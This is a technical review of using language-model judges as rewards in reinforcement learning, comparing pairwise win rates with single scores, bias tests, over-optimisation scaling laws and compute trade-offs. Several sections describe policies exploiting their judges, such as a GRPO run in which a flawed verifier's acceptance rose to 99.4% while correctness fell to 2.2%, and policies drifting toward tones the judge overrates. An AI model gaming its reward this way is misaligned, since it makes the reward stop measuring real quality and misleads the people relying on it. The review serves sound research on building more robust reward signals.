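Irrelevant changes in style sway judges more when the judges compare two responses than when they score each one alone. But in the few training runs that tested the effect of format separately, policies trained on win rates mostly did better than policies trained on single scores. Both findings can be true because a test of a judge's bias doesn't measure how well a policy trained with that judge performs.

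### Why accuracy on a fixed test is not enough

A fixed test measures a judge's error rate on responses collected in advance, but training changes the responses. Suppose a judge ranks 95% of test pairs correctly, and most of its mistakes involve responses that cite invented studies. If the policy occasionally writes such a response and the judge overrates it, GRPO makes similar responses more probable. The next groups contain more of them, so the judge's error rate in training can climb far above 5% even though the judge hasn't changed.

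*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an extreme example of exploitation. During GRPO training, the share of answers that a flawed verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This took only 320 sampled responses per run, and all five runs showed the same pattern. However, 56% of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so GRPO only had to reinforce errors the model was already making.

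A fixed test can also underestimate how well a judge works in training. In *Writing-Zero*, the pairwise judge agreed with human preferences less often than the scalar model did, but the policy trained with it wrote better. Some unwanted changes are also not exploitation. When NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano, the policy's reasoning grew longer, but the judge was never shown that reasoning.

### How over-optimisation develops

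Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy is optimised further towards a judge's preferences. Human judgements would have cost too much, so in their place they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the pairs to train scalar reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against these smaller models. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

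They fitted one formula to reinforcement learning and another to best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point. The constant α describes the early gain and β the later loss. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

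Larger reward models and more training pairs gave higher gold rewards, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

Random errors alone would not explain the fall in quality. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so average quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as the judge overrating a feature more and more as the policy exaggerates it.

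These reward models learned from pairs but scored responses one at a time, so the experiment did not compare formats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the effect of the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the most quality that optimisation can gain is:

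gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, M the number of training comparisons, σ the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt. In the experiments, the best achievable gold reward closely followed the predicted square root of log M.

A developer should therefore let K grow only about as fast as log(pM). If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log(pM) from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports only about twice the divergence. Aouad and colleagues selected from up to 8,192 existing responses per prompt and did not train a policy. Online training can diverge further, because it can make responses common that the original policy almost never produced.

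### Adding features that judges like

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how irrelevant features affect the two formats. They had a language model rewrite responses to be more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering and agreeable. They told it to change only the tone and keep the factual content, including any mistakes.

The judges were a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. In the pairwise format, a judge compared each pair in both orders and could choose either response or a tie. In the pointwise format, it scored each response from 1 to 7. Both formats used the probabilities the judge assigned to its possible verdicts.

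The first experiment used MT-Bench, with responses from six models to 80 questions. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which response a judge preferred, rewrote the other one and asked again. If the judge now preferred the rewritten response, they counted a flip. The table averages over the three styles:

| Judge | Flips with single scores | Flips with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
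| Llama 3.3, 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Overall, the judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of cases with paired comparisons and 9% with single scores. The three styles had nearly equal effects, and the large judges were not consistently more resistant than the small ones.

The second experiment used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program could check. GPT-4 wrote responses that followed all three, along with restyled versions that still followed them. The judges had to assess only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie. Single scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%.

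A judge whose scores barely distinguished between responses would also do well on the first two experiments. If it gave every response a 6, for example, its preferences would never flip. The third experiment helps rule out this explanation. The two large judges evaluated pairs in which one response followed every instruction and the other broke one, two or three of them. When the faulty response was made more assertive, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, especially with one or two broken instructions. Accuracy with single scores hardly changed, so those scores did reflect real faults.

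The 35% figure probably overstates the effect of style alone. Tripathi and colleagues did not include a neutral rewrite to measure how often preferences flip for other reasons, and OpenAI's o3-mini may have improved responses from much weaker models while changing their tone. They also did not test judges that reason before deciding. Other researchers have raised the scores or rankings of poor responses by deliberately manipulating judges.

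### Why a small difference can decide a comparison

Tripathi and colleagues argue that seeing two responses together amplifies differences that don't matter. Suppose eight explanations of why bread rises are equally good, but four have a more confident tone. A judge that reads each alone may give all eight a 6, so the group provides no training signal for GRPO. In a paired comparison, both explanations contain the same facts, so the judge has mainly tone to choose by. If the confident explanation wins every mixed pair and all other pairs tie, the four confident explanations get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1.

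Single scores avoid this only when they are too coarse to register the tone. If the judge gives the confident explanations 6.1 and the others 6.0, GRPO's division by the standard deviation again produces +1 and −1. Averaging over a judge's possible scores improves resolution, so it can also bring back small biases. In comparisons, the sensitivity that lets tone decide the result also helps a judge detect that one explanation leaves out the yeast.

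### Win rates in training

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found an advantage for comparisons in training. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. When the judge scored each story against a whole rubric, the scores rose almost to the maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original model did not consistently improve.

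Their own method compares every pair in a group of eight on one criterion at a time and rewards each story for its win rate. It starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13. To separate the effects of the format and the schedule, they also trained versions with only one of the two changes. The win rates below are against the original model, and the last two columns come from evaluations that score stories on a rubric:

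| Reward | Criteria | FictionBench, win rate | Creative Writing, win rate | Creative Writing, score | LechMazur, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | All at once | 57.5% | 61.1% | 48.5 | 80.3 |
| Win rates | All at once | 69.6% | 68.2% | 47.6 | 82.0 |
| Single scores | Added gradually | 55.7% | 61.4% | 49.8 | 79.6 |
| Win rates | Added gradually | 73.9% | 69.3% | 50.1 | 80.9 |

On FictionBench, switching from single scores to win rates added 12 points with all the criteria at once and 18 with the gradual schedule. But the benchmark makes 280 comparisons on only 20 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of roughly three to eight points. The advantage was also much smaller when the evaluation used scores, and in one case reversed. Comparisons may have detected improvements that scores missed, or the evaluating model, GPT-5.2, may favour some of the same superficial features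 as the training judge when comparing stories.

Human readers preferred the full method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which is good evidence of real improvement, but they did not compare the two formats. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the format made little difference. With the gradual schedule, the score improved by 13.4% with single scores and 14.6% with win rates. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria, such as whether a response lists all the side effects of a treatment, are easier to score in isolation.

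They argue that an absolute score is a fixed target, which a policy can raise without improving, whereas the average win rate within a group stays at one half. This is only a partial explanation, because GRPO subtracts the group average in both formats, so the policy is never rewarded for raising it. A constant average can also hide exploitation. If florid endings win more comparisons, the policy becomes more florid while the average reward stays the same. Detecting this takes a separate evaluation, like Meta's checks with a second judge.

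Once most stories score close to the maximum, single scores hardly separate them. The updates also shrink, because the version of GRPO used here does not divide by the standard deviation. Win rates still separate the stories, which may be why training continued to help.

But win rates did not prevent over-optimisation. When Motwani and colleagues trained policies on a single criterion, apparently with the same win-rate reward, performance on that criterion kept improving while overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Changing the criteria was therefore an important part of the method. Without the gradual schedule, the entropy of the policy's output, a measure of its variety, fell to 83% of its initial value within 300 steps, compared with 93% at the end of training with the schedule.

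### The same scores, turned into win rates

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the reward formula. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on scores from UnifiedReward, a model that judges each image alone. The scores rose, but the images became unnaturally dark. They then converted the same scores into win rates by checking which image in each pair scored higher. Judging by the sample images, this greatly reduced the darkening.

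No judge saw two images together in this version, so the improvement must come from discarding the size of the gaps between scores. An image that exploits the judge and scores far above the rest of its group gets a smaller advantage with win rates than with raw scores. A developer can switch from raw scores to win rates without any extra calls to the judge.

Using win rates instead of raw scores raised the result only slightly, from 63.6 to 64.3, on a test of how well images match their prompts. Training with a judge that compared images directly raised it to 69.5, but that judge was a different model, so the larger gain may not be due to the format.

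Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the direct comparisons at random, which lowered the result only to 67.9. This shows that the method tolerates noise, but not that it resists exploitation, because a policy can learn to trigger only errors that are consistent.

### Order effects

A pairwise verdict can also depend on the order of the two responses, as in the reversal test with edited images by Bai and colleagues. The table sets the changed verdicts beside the judges' accuracy, and the last column is calculated from the others:

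| Judge | Accuracy, first order | Accuracy, reversed | Verdict changed | Accuracy when both orders agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% | 59.9% | 44.1% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 51.5% | 54.7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 65.8% | 25.5% | 71% |

Average accuracy doesn't show how often a judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped, because a judge that does so is right in exactly one of the two orders. The largest judge was equally accurate in both orders but still changed its verdict on a quarter of the pairs. On pairs where each kept its verdict in both orders, the first and third judges were equally accurate, so the larger judge's advantage was that it kept its verdict more often. The second judge was close to guessing, and random guessing would change the verdict half the time.

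Wang and colleagues measured 22 seconds of judging per step when the judge compared every pair within each of four groups of 16 in a single order, and 5 seconds when it gave single scores. Judging each pair in both orders would take about 44 seconds if the time grew in proportion to the number of calls. If the developer then counted a pair as tied whenever the verdict changed with the order, 44% of the pairs would be tied with the first judge in the table.

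Judging each pair once in random order takes half as many judge calls as judging it in both orders, and the policy can't exploit position bias because it doesn't control where its response appears. Judging both orders doesn't remove a preference for style either, since Tripathi and colleagues did so and still found flips in 35% of cases.

### How both findings can hold

Tripathi and colleagues changed the style of one response and measured whether the verdict changed. In training, style and substance vary together, and the policy learns from whichever decides more comparisons. Suppose a pairwise judge adds half a point to a confident response's score, and the true differences between the two responses in a pair are normally distributed around zero. The confident response wins 60% of the time if the standard deviation is two points, and 84% of the time if it is half a point.

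As with single scores, the same bias therefore does more harm once the responses have become alike. It stops mattering when all the responses in a group are equally confident, because other differences then decide the comparisons. But a judge that always prefers the more confident response can keep pushing the policy toward greater confidence, because some response in the group will usually be slightly more confident than the rest.

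The experiments also used different judges. Tripathi and colleagues took verdicts directly from token probabilities, while the pairwise judge in *Pref-GRPO* reasons before giving a verdict and the judge in *Rubric Curriculum RL* considers one criterion at a time. Tone may influence the answer less when the question is narrow, but the judges in the formatting experiment also had a narrow task, and irrelevant features still affected their verdicts.

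The bias experiments are a good reason to check a pairwise judge for stylistic preferences, but not to assume it will train a worse policy. A more direct test would train two copies of a policy with the same judge, one in each format. Researchers could then measure how much more assertive, wordy or flattering each copy had become, and ask people to compare the copies' responses without knowing which copy produced them.

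### Designs with one or two verdicts per response

Cheap designs make each response's reward depend on very few verdicts. For a group of 16, the numbers are:

| Design | Verdicts per response |
|---|---|
| One anchor or reference | 1, except for an anchor from the group |
| Knockout | 1 for half the group, 2 for a quarter |
| Ring | 2 |
| Seeded knockout | 2 for about half the group, more for the rest |
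| Double elimination | At least 2 |
| Swiss | 4 |
| Round robin | 15 |

Suppose one response is the best in the group and each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. If the response is compared once, it loses 20% of the time. In a ring, it loses both comparisons 4% of the time and one of them 32% of the time. In a round robin, it wins fewer than half its comparisons only about 0.4% of the time. Bai and colleagues also note that in sparse designs, a response's reward depends on which partners it happens to face.

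More verdicts reduce the effect of random errors and of the order in which the judge sees the responses, but not the effect of a preference for style that the judge applies in every comparison.

With a single comparison, the choice of reference also matters. If a confident tone is enough to beat a fixed reference answer, like the one Nanbeige LLM Lab used, every confident response earns the reward. *Writing-Zero* takes its reference from the current group of responses, so the reference sounds more confident as the policy does, and a confident tone alone is eventually no longer enough to win.

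## On a fixed budget, should compute go to more comparisons, repeated scores or a better judge?

Most experiments in which comparisons beat single scores also gave the pairwise judge more compute, so we can't tell whether the format or the extra judging produced the gain. In one experiment with roughly equal budgets, averaging four single scores trained a better policy than using a pairwise judge, but the questions had correct answers. On open-ended tasks, comparisons do better than single scores but use several times as much compute. Training the judge or giving it a reference answer can help about as much as using a far larger model.

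### Learning to score from pairs

Song and colleagues trained IRPM, their pointwise judge, on about 21,000 pairs in which people had clearly preferred one response. For each pair, the judge writes four critiques of the preferred response and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. A critique of the preferred response earns +1 if its score is above the rejected response's mean score, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for critiques of the rejected response. GRPO then makes the successful critiques more likely.

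Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the rejected one gets 6, 6, 5 and 4. The means are 6.75 and 5.25. The critique that gave the preferred response a 5 earns −1, for an advantage of −1.73, and the other three earn +1, for an advantage of +0.58 each. All four critiques of the rejected response earn +1, so their advantages are zero and they have no effect. If people had called the preferred response "much better", the rule would add a margin of one point. The two scores of 6 would then be too high and earn −1.

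This reward does not depend on how far a score lies beyond the threshold. Song and colleagues also tried rewarding each critique with the Bradley–Terry probability, which keeps rising as the gap between scores grows. That version collapsed because the judge kept widening gaps between responses it had already ordered correctly.

They present the resulting scores as comparable across groups of responses. But every reward depends on two responses to the same prompt, so only the written scale in the judge's instructions links a 7 on one prompt to a 7 on another. That link is necessary for monitoring progress, though not for GRPO.

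To test the format, they trained three judges from the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same pairs:

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, with reasoning | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| Pointwise, with reasoning (IRPM) | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Scalar | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |

The two averages are almost equal, but the pairwise judge's lead on RM-Bench comes from 4,000 cases, while JudgeBench has only 350, too few to rule out chance as the cause of a difference there. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can ignore style, so a trained pairwise judge can do well on such a test, even though Tripathi and colleagues found that tone easily sways untrained ones. With 8-billion-parameter judges and the same number of verdicts during training, the pairwise judge was ahead by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

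Both reasoning judges beat the scalar model by more than five points, so in this test reasoning mattered far more than format.

### What repeated scores buy

A pointwise judge that writes out its reasoning gives somewhat different scores each time, and a developer can average them. These are Song and colleagues' results for the 32-billion-parameter judge on four benchmarks:

| Scores averaged per response | Accuracy | Ties |
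|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 79.6% | 2.3% |
| 8 | 81.4% | 0.47% |

Breaking ties explains only part of the gain from averaging eight scores. A tie counts as half right, so even if averaging had correctly resolved every tie it broke, accuracy would have risen by less than four points. It rose by 4.2, so averaging must also have reversed some wrong verdicts.

For a single pair, reaching this accuracy by scoring each response eight times takes 16 calls, while a pairwise judge needs one. The gap narrows in larger groups if every pair is compared. That takes as many calls as scoring each response 3.5 times in a group of eight, or 7.5 times in a group of 16. A fair test of comparing all pairs in a group of 16 would therefore compare it with averaging about seven scores per response, rather than using a single score.

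Repeating scores also improved accuracy more per unit of computation than enlarging the judge. With single scores, IRPM averaged 74.9% with 8 billion parameters, 76.7% with 14 billion and 77.2% with 32 billion. Moving from the smallest judge to the largest adds 2.3 points and roughly quadruples the computation, while scoring twice with the largest adds 2.4 points and doubles it. Training did better still, since the trained 8-billion-parameter judge beat the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, which averaged 73.8%.

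### IRPM in training

Song and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on general questions with different judges and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Training with single IRPM scores raised accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, which they report is higher than with *Reward Reasoning Model* or a scalar model. To beat RM-R1, another pairwise judge, they averaged four scores per response. This raised accuracy to 56.6% and used about as much computation as the pairwise judges.

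With a 14-billion-parameter policy, IRPM raised MMLU-Pro accuracy from 53.3% to 65.0%. Song and colleagues compare this with a policy that was trained with the correct answers and on four times as much data, which reached 66.6%. IRPM's result is impressive for a judge with no answer key, but a capable judge can often check an answer by solving the question itself, which it can't do for an essay. The pairwise judges were also trained on different data, so the format was not the only difference.

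For a group of eight, IRPM needs eight judgments per prompt, while *Reward Reasoning Model* makes 32. Song and colleagues measured the time savings against RM-R1, after training all three judges from the same 32-billion-parameter model. They used eight GPUs to train each judge and 16 for reinforcement learning, half of them running the judge. The last column follows from those numbers:

| Judge | Judge training | Reinforcement learning | Judging per step | Total GPU hours |
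|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 21 h | 38 h | 133 s | 776 |
| IRPM | 82 h | 47 h | 210 s | 1,408 |
| RM-R1 | 60 h | 108 h | 560 s | 2,208 |

IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saved 61 hours of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used twice as many GPUs as training the judge, so IRPM compares even better in GPU hours, with 176 more spent on training the judge and 976 saved. Each further reinforcement learning run with the same judge would save another 976 GPU hours.

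However, these savings appear to apply to single scores, while the win over RM-R1 used four scores per response. The results therefore don't show the savings and the better policy in the same setup.

### Comparisons on open-ended tasks

The best evidence against single scores comes from *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended requests, using groups of eight responses and three to five rubric criteria per request. The judge compares every pair of responses on each criterion, which gives each response a win rate for every criterion.

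The method gives more weight to criteria that separate the responses and less to those that duplicate others, then combines these weights with the ones in the rubric. It builds two reference profiles from the highest and lowest weighted win rates found in the group on each criterion. The reward depends on a response's distance from both profiles:

reward = distance to worst / (distance to worst + distance to best)

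One of eight poems in their worked example lay 0.232 from the worst profile and 0.013 from the best, so its reward was 0.95.

When Shen and colleagues replaced the win rates with separate scores for each response and criterion but kept the same formula, the trained policy's average over four benchmarks fell from 63.02 to 57.86, a drop of 5.16 points. The budgets behind these two figures do not appear to match:

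| Judging | Calls per group | Judge tokens in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one criterion per call | 112 | 2.00 billion | 63.02 |
| Pairs, all criteria in one call | 28 | 0.52 billion | 62.23 |
| Pairs, one overall preference | 28 | 0.58 billion | 61.79 |
| Single scores, same formula | Not listed | Not listed | 57.86 |
| Single scores, best standard method | 8 | 0.07 billion | 56.09 |

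If the judge scored each criterion in a separate call, a group with four criteria would take 32 calls. At 1,070 tokens per call, as in the other pointwise methods, each group would use about 34,000 tokens, compared with 260,000 for the pairwise version. With 260,000 tokens, the judge could score each criterion seven times, but the study did not test this. The judge also gave its verdicts without reasoning and always chose the most probable one. Single scores tend to produce many ties under those conditions.

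The evaluation may favour comparisons too. Nearly two thirds of the 5.16 points come from AlpacaEval 2, where the judge compares each response with another model's. The pairwise version led by 13 points there, but by only 1.9 on WritingBench. The same Qwen model was the judge in both training and evaluation, so a policy that had learned what wins this judge's comparisons had an advantage on AlpacaEval 2.

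More judge calls did not guarantee a better policy. When Shen and colleagues rewarded each response with a weighted average of its win rates from the 112 verdicts per group, the policy scored 59.83, lower than the 61.79 from 28 overall preferences. Replacing the weighted average with the distance formula raised the score by 3.2 points without extra judging. These are single training runs, so differences of a point or so may be chance. Still, developers can try another reward formula before they pay for more verdicts.

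### Four formats with the policy as judge

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a report from Meta, compared four formats on 1,000 prompts from real conversations. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and an untrained copy of the same model was the judge. The anchor was a random member of the group. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the calls in the table follow from groups of eight:

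| Format | Calls per group | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| One anchor | 14 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All lists of three | 56 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

On hard prompts, results improved steadily as the amount of judging increased, and training with single scores did not improve the policy. On the other two tests, lists of three did no better than pairs, although the judge read 50% more responses. Creative writing results are uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, so the formats may not differ there.

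Aggarwal and colleagues present this as a test of using more compute for judging, and it works as one. It doesn't show whether comparing responses is better than scoring them, because it lacks a control that scores every response seven times, which would also have taken 56 calls. Averaging those scores might have helped a judge this small more than comparing did, or the judge might have made the same mistakes all seven times.

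### A larger judge or a better-trained one

The same report tests judge quality with the format held constant. Aggarwal and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter policy on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a simple program can't check. Every judge scored one response at a time without seeing the correct answer. The results are averages over five mathematics contests:

| Judge | Policy's score |
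|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Scalar model, 8B | 36.0 |
| The policy's own model, 1.7B | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on another model's responses | 40.4 to 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's responses | 43.4 |

For the last judge's training, the policy wrote 16 responses to each problem and GPT-OSS-120B labeled each one right or wrong. The judge earned a reward when its verdict matched the label. A policy trained with this judge did better than one trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, even though this judge had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's labels.

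This result favors training over size, but using the trained judge doesn't reduce the computation per verdict. Qwen3-32B uses all of its 32 billion parameters for each token, while GPT-OSS-120B uses only 5.1 billion, so the nominally smaller judge needs about six times as much computation per token. It also took 128 GPUs to train, twice as many as the policy.

Judge training may also be hard to reuse. Judges trained on responses from a weaker Llama model or a stronger Qwen model became more accurate on those models' responses, but they produced slightly worse policies than the untrained judge did. A developer may therefore have to retrain the judge for each new policy. However, the differences are only one to three points on small contests, so this finding needs replication.

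Starting from a capable judge mattered too. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own responses, the policy scored 37.8, a point lower than when the untrained copy was the judge.

Better information improved the small judge and took less computation than switching to a larger one. Given the correct answers, the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge raised the policy's score to 40.7. This gain was more than half of that from switching to Qwen3-32B without the answers, which takes about 19 times the computation per token. Essays have no correct answers, but a rubric or a good reference response can serve a similar purpose.

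### Smaller judges

The judge in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a language model's internal state after the model has processed a response and one criterion. It returns the probability that the response meets the criterion, without generating any text. Only the classifier needs training. For the judge used in reinforcement learning, this took GPT-4o's labels on 500 responses, which cost about $2.43.

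They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions using probes of four sizes and an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts. They report agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of responses as macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights met and unmet criteria equally. The probes in that test had the same design as those used to train Qwen but learned from more labels.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's rubric score |
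|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.232 |
| Probe, 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8B | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Agreement rises with probe size, but the policy's score peaks with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. Xie and colleagues found that larger probes more often gave rewards near the limit of the scale, which left GRPO fewer differences to learn from. A developer who chose the most accurate probe would have trained the worst policy. Each probe trained only one policy, so some of this pattern may be chance.

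The 1.7-billion-parameter probe also beat the 8-billion-parameter judge with much less computation, using 2.3 hours of cumulative judging time instead of 25.0. Elapsed time fell only from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes, because many judgments ran in parallel and most of the run was spent on the policy itself.

The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels and GPT-4o also graded the final policies. The 8-billion-parameter judge had no such training. Human readers preferred the probe-trained policy to the original model in 72 of 100 cases, which shows real improvement, but they did not compare it with the policy trained by the larger judge. The result is good evidence that a small trained judge can replace a larger untrained one on a narrow task, but weaker evidence about judges in general.

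### Shorter verdicts and fewer calls

A developer can also keep the same judge but have it write less. When Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to give only a score, its average accuracy fell from 74.0% to 71.6%. It fell by 3.6 points on JudgeBench, which has hard reasoning problems, and by 1.1 points on RM-Bench.

In the earlier example of short answers, dropping the 1,000 tokens of reasoning would cut the GPU time for a score from 11,000 units to little more than 1,000. Repeating a score helps when each call produces new reasoning, but ten scores without reasoning can't recover the lost accuracy. They are all draws from one fixed distribution, and the developer can get its average from the token probabilities in a single call.

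The written critique also gives developers something to inspect when the policy begins to exploit the judge, which a bare score does not. Song and colleagues had GPT-5 guess the scores from the critiques alone, and its guesses correlated at 0.89 with the judge's actual scores.

Judging all the criteria in one call looks like a safer way to save compute. In *MatrixReward*, this cut the judge's token use by 74% but lowered the policy's average score by 0.79 points. Most of the saving comes from processing each pair once instead of four times, so it should be largest for long responses.

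### The policy as its own judge

Using the policy as the judge removes the need to train or store a second model. But each judgment still takes a lot of compute if the policy is large, and training risks rewarding mistakes that the policy can't recognise. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limited that risk in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, where they trained agents to fix software. They used tests to decide whether an attempt succeeded, and used the policy only to compare failed attempts at the same task and pick the one that made more progress.

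The judging copy of the policy also sees the correct fix, which the acting copy never sees. Wu and colleagues shorten the judge's input by removing the agent's reasoning and truncating long tool outputs. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the preferences into a reward between −0.15 and +0.15, so a failed attempt can never earn as much as a successful one, which gets 1. The comparisons still provide a signal when all eight attempts fail and the tests provide none.

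For up to four failed attempts, the policy compares every pair. For more than four, it uses a Swiss tournament, which takes 20 comparisons instead of 28 for eight attempts but saves no comparisons for six.

| Policy and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | With self-judging | SWE-bench-Live, tests only | With self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
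| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

All six results improved, by a modest 0.9 to 2.6 points. Only the 32-billion-parameter policy's gain on SWE-bench Verified is smaller than the standard deviation between evaluation runs. Random rewards of the same size left accuracy at 30.9%, so the preferences themselves carried useful information.

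The table also allows a rough comparison at equal compute. The 14-billion-parameter policy did better on both benchmarks after 270 steps with self-judging than after 400 steps without it. If the comparisons made each step no more than 48% longer, they were a better use of compute than further training. The judge reads attempts the policy has already made, while every additional attempt requires the agent to work through the software again.

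Wu and colleagues did not test a stronger judge in the same role. In the Meta experiments on mathematics, the policy gained less than half as much from self-judging as from the trained 32-billion-parameter judge.

### One budget spent four ways

A developer with enough compute to generate eight answers to a prompt and compare every pair could instead generate more answers and judge each one fewer times. The more informative option for training the policy depends on how noisy the judgments are and how much compute each answer takes to generate.

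A simple measure of the signal from one group is:

signal = (n − 1) × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in rewards that comes from real differences in quality. Noise weakens the correlation between the reward and any feature that makes a response better, and the square of that correlation falls in proportion to reliability. The other factor is n−1 because the variance of a weak correlation estimated from n responses is about 1/(n−1). Eight perfectly judged responses would provide a signal of 7.

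If the random error in a single score has the same variance as true quality within the group, one score has a reliability of 1/2. Averaging two scores raises it to 2/3, and averaging three raises it to 3/4. We also assume that each comparison measures the difference between two responses with the same error variance as a single score. That is half the error variance from subtracting two scores, so the assumption favours comparing. A round robin of eight responses then reduces the error variance to 1/8 of a single score's, which gives a reliability of 8/9.

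For costs, let the policy and the judge be the same size, with prompts of 200 tokens, verdicts of 1,000 and a written token again costing ten times as much as one read. The table shows the largest group the budget allows for answers of 800 and 16,000 tokens:

| Judging | Group size, short answers | Signal | Group size, long answers | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 8 | 6.2 | 8 | 6.2 |
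| Score once | 20 | 9.5 | 13 | 6.0 |
| Score twice | 13 | 8.0 | 11 | 6.7 |
| Score three times | 9 | 6.0 | 10 | 6.8 |

With short answers, scoring a larger group once is clearly best. Even perfect comparisons could not raise the signal from eight responses above 7. With long answers, each extra response takes a lot of compute, so more careful judging is worthwhile, and ten or eleven responses with two or three scores each do slightly better than either extreme. The calculation leaves out the policy update, which also takes longer for larger groups. Including it would further favour careful judging.

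The advantage comes from having more responses, not from putting them in one group. Two groups of 10, each for a different prompt, would have a combined signal of 9.0, nearly the same as one group of 20.

A larger group also helps a developer who prefers comparisons. Comparing 19 short answers with one anchor takes about as much compute as the round robin of eight and, under the same assumptions, gives a signal of about 9.5. *ArenaRL* offers some support for this, since its seeded knockout among 16 responses trained a better policy than a round robin of eight with almost the same number of comparisons.

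Larger groups do not always help, however. When Song and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 71.6% with two critiques per response to 74.0% with four, but was 73.7% with eight.

Comparing every pair works better when the responses are very similar. With short answers, a round robin of eight does better than 20 single scores once the error variance is more than 2.6 times the variance of true quality, which means noise makes up over 72% of the variance in single scores. Scores in *ArenaRL*'s example group were roughly that noisy, and training can push a policy towards this point by making its responses more alike.

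All these figures depend on errors being random, but many errors are not. Averaging eight IRPM scores reduced the error rate from 22.8% to 18.6%, so more than four fifths of the disagreement with the benchmarks' labels remained. Some of that disagreement may come from wrong labels, but much of the rest is probably error that the judge repeats every time. One score from a judge four times as large takes about as much compute as four scores from the smaller one, and the larger judge may avoid some of these repeated mistakes.

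Before training starts, a developer can find out which kind of error dominates by taking a few hundred responses with trusted labels and having the judge score each one many times. If the average scores still disagree with the labels, the money is better spent on a stronger judge, further training or a reference answer than on more scores.
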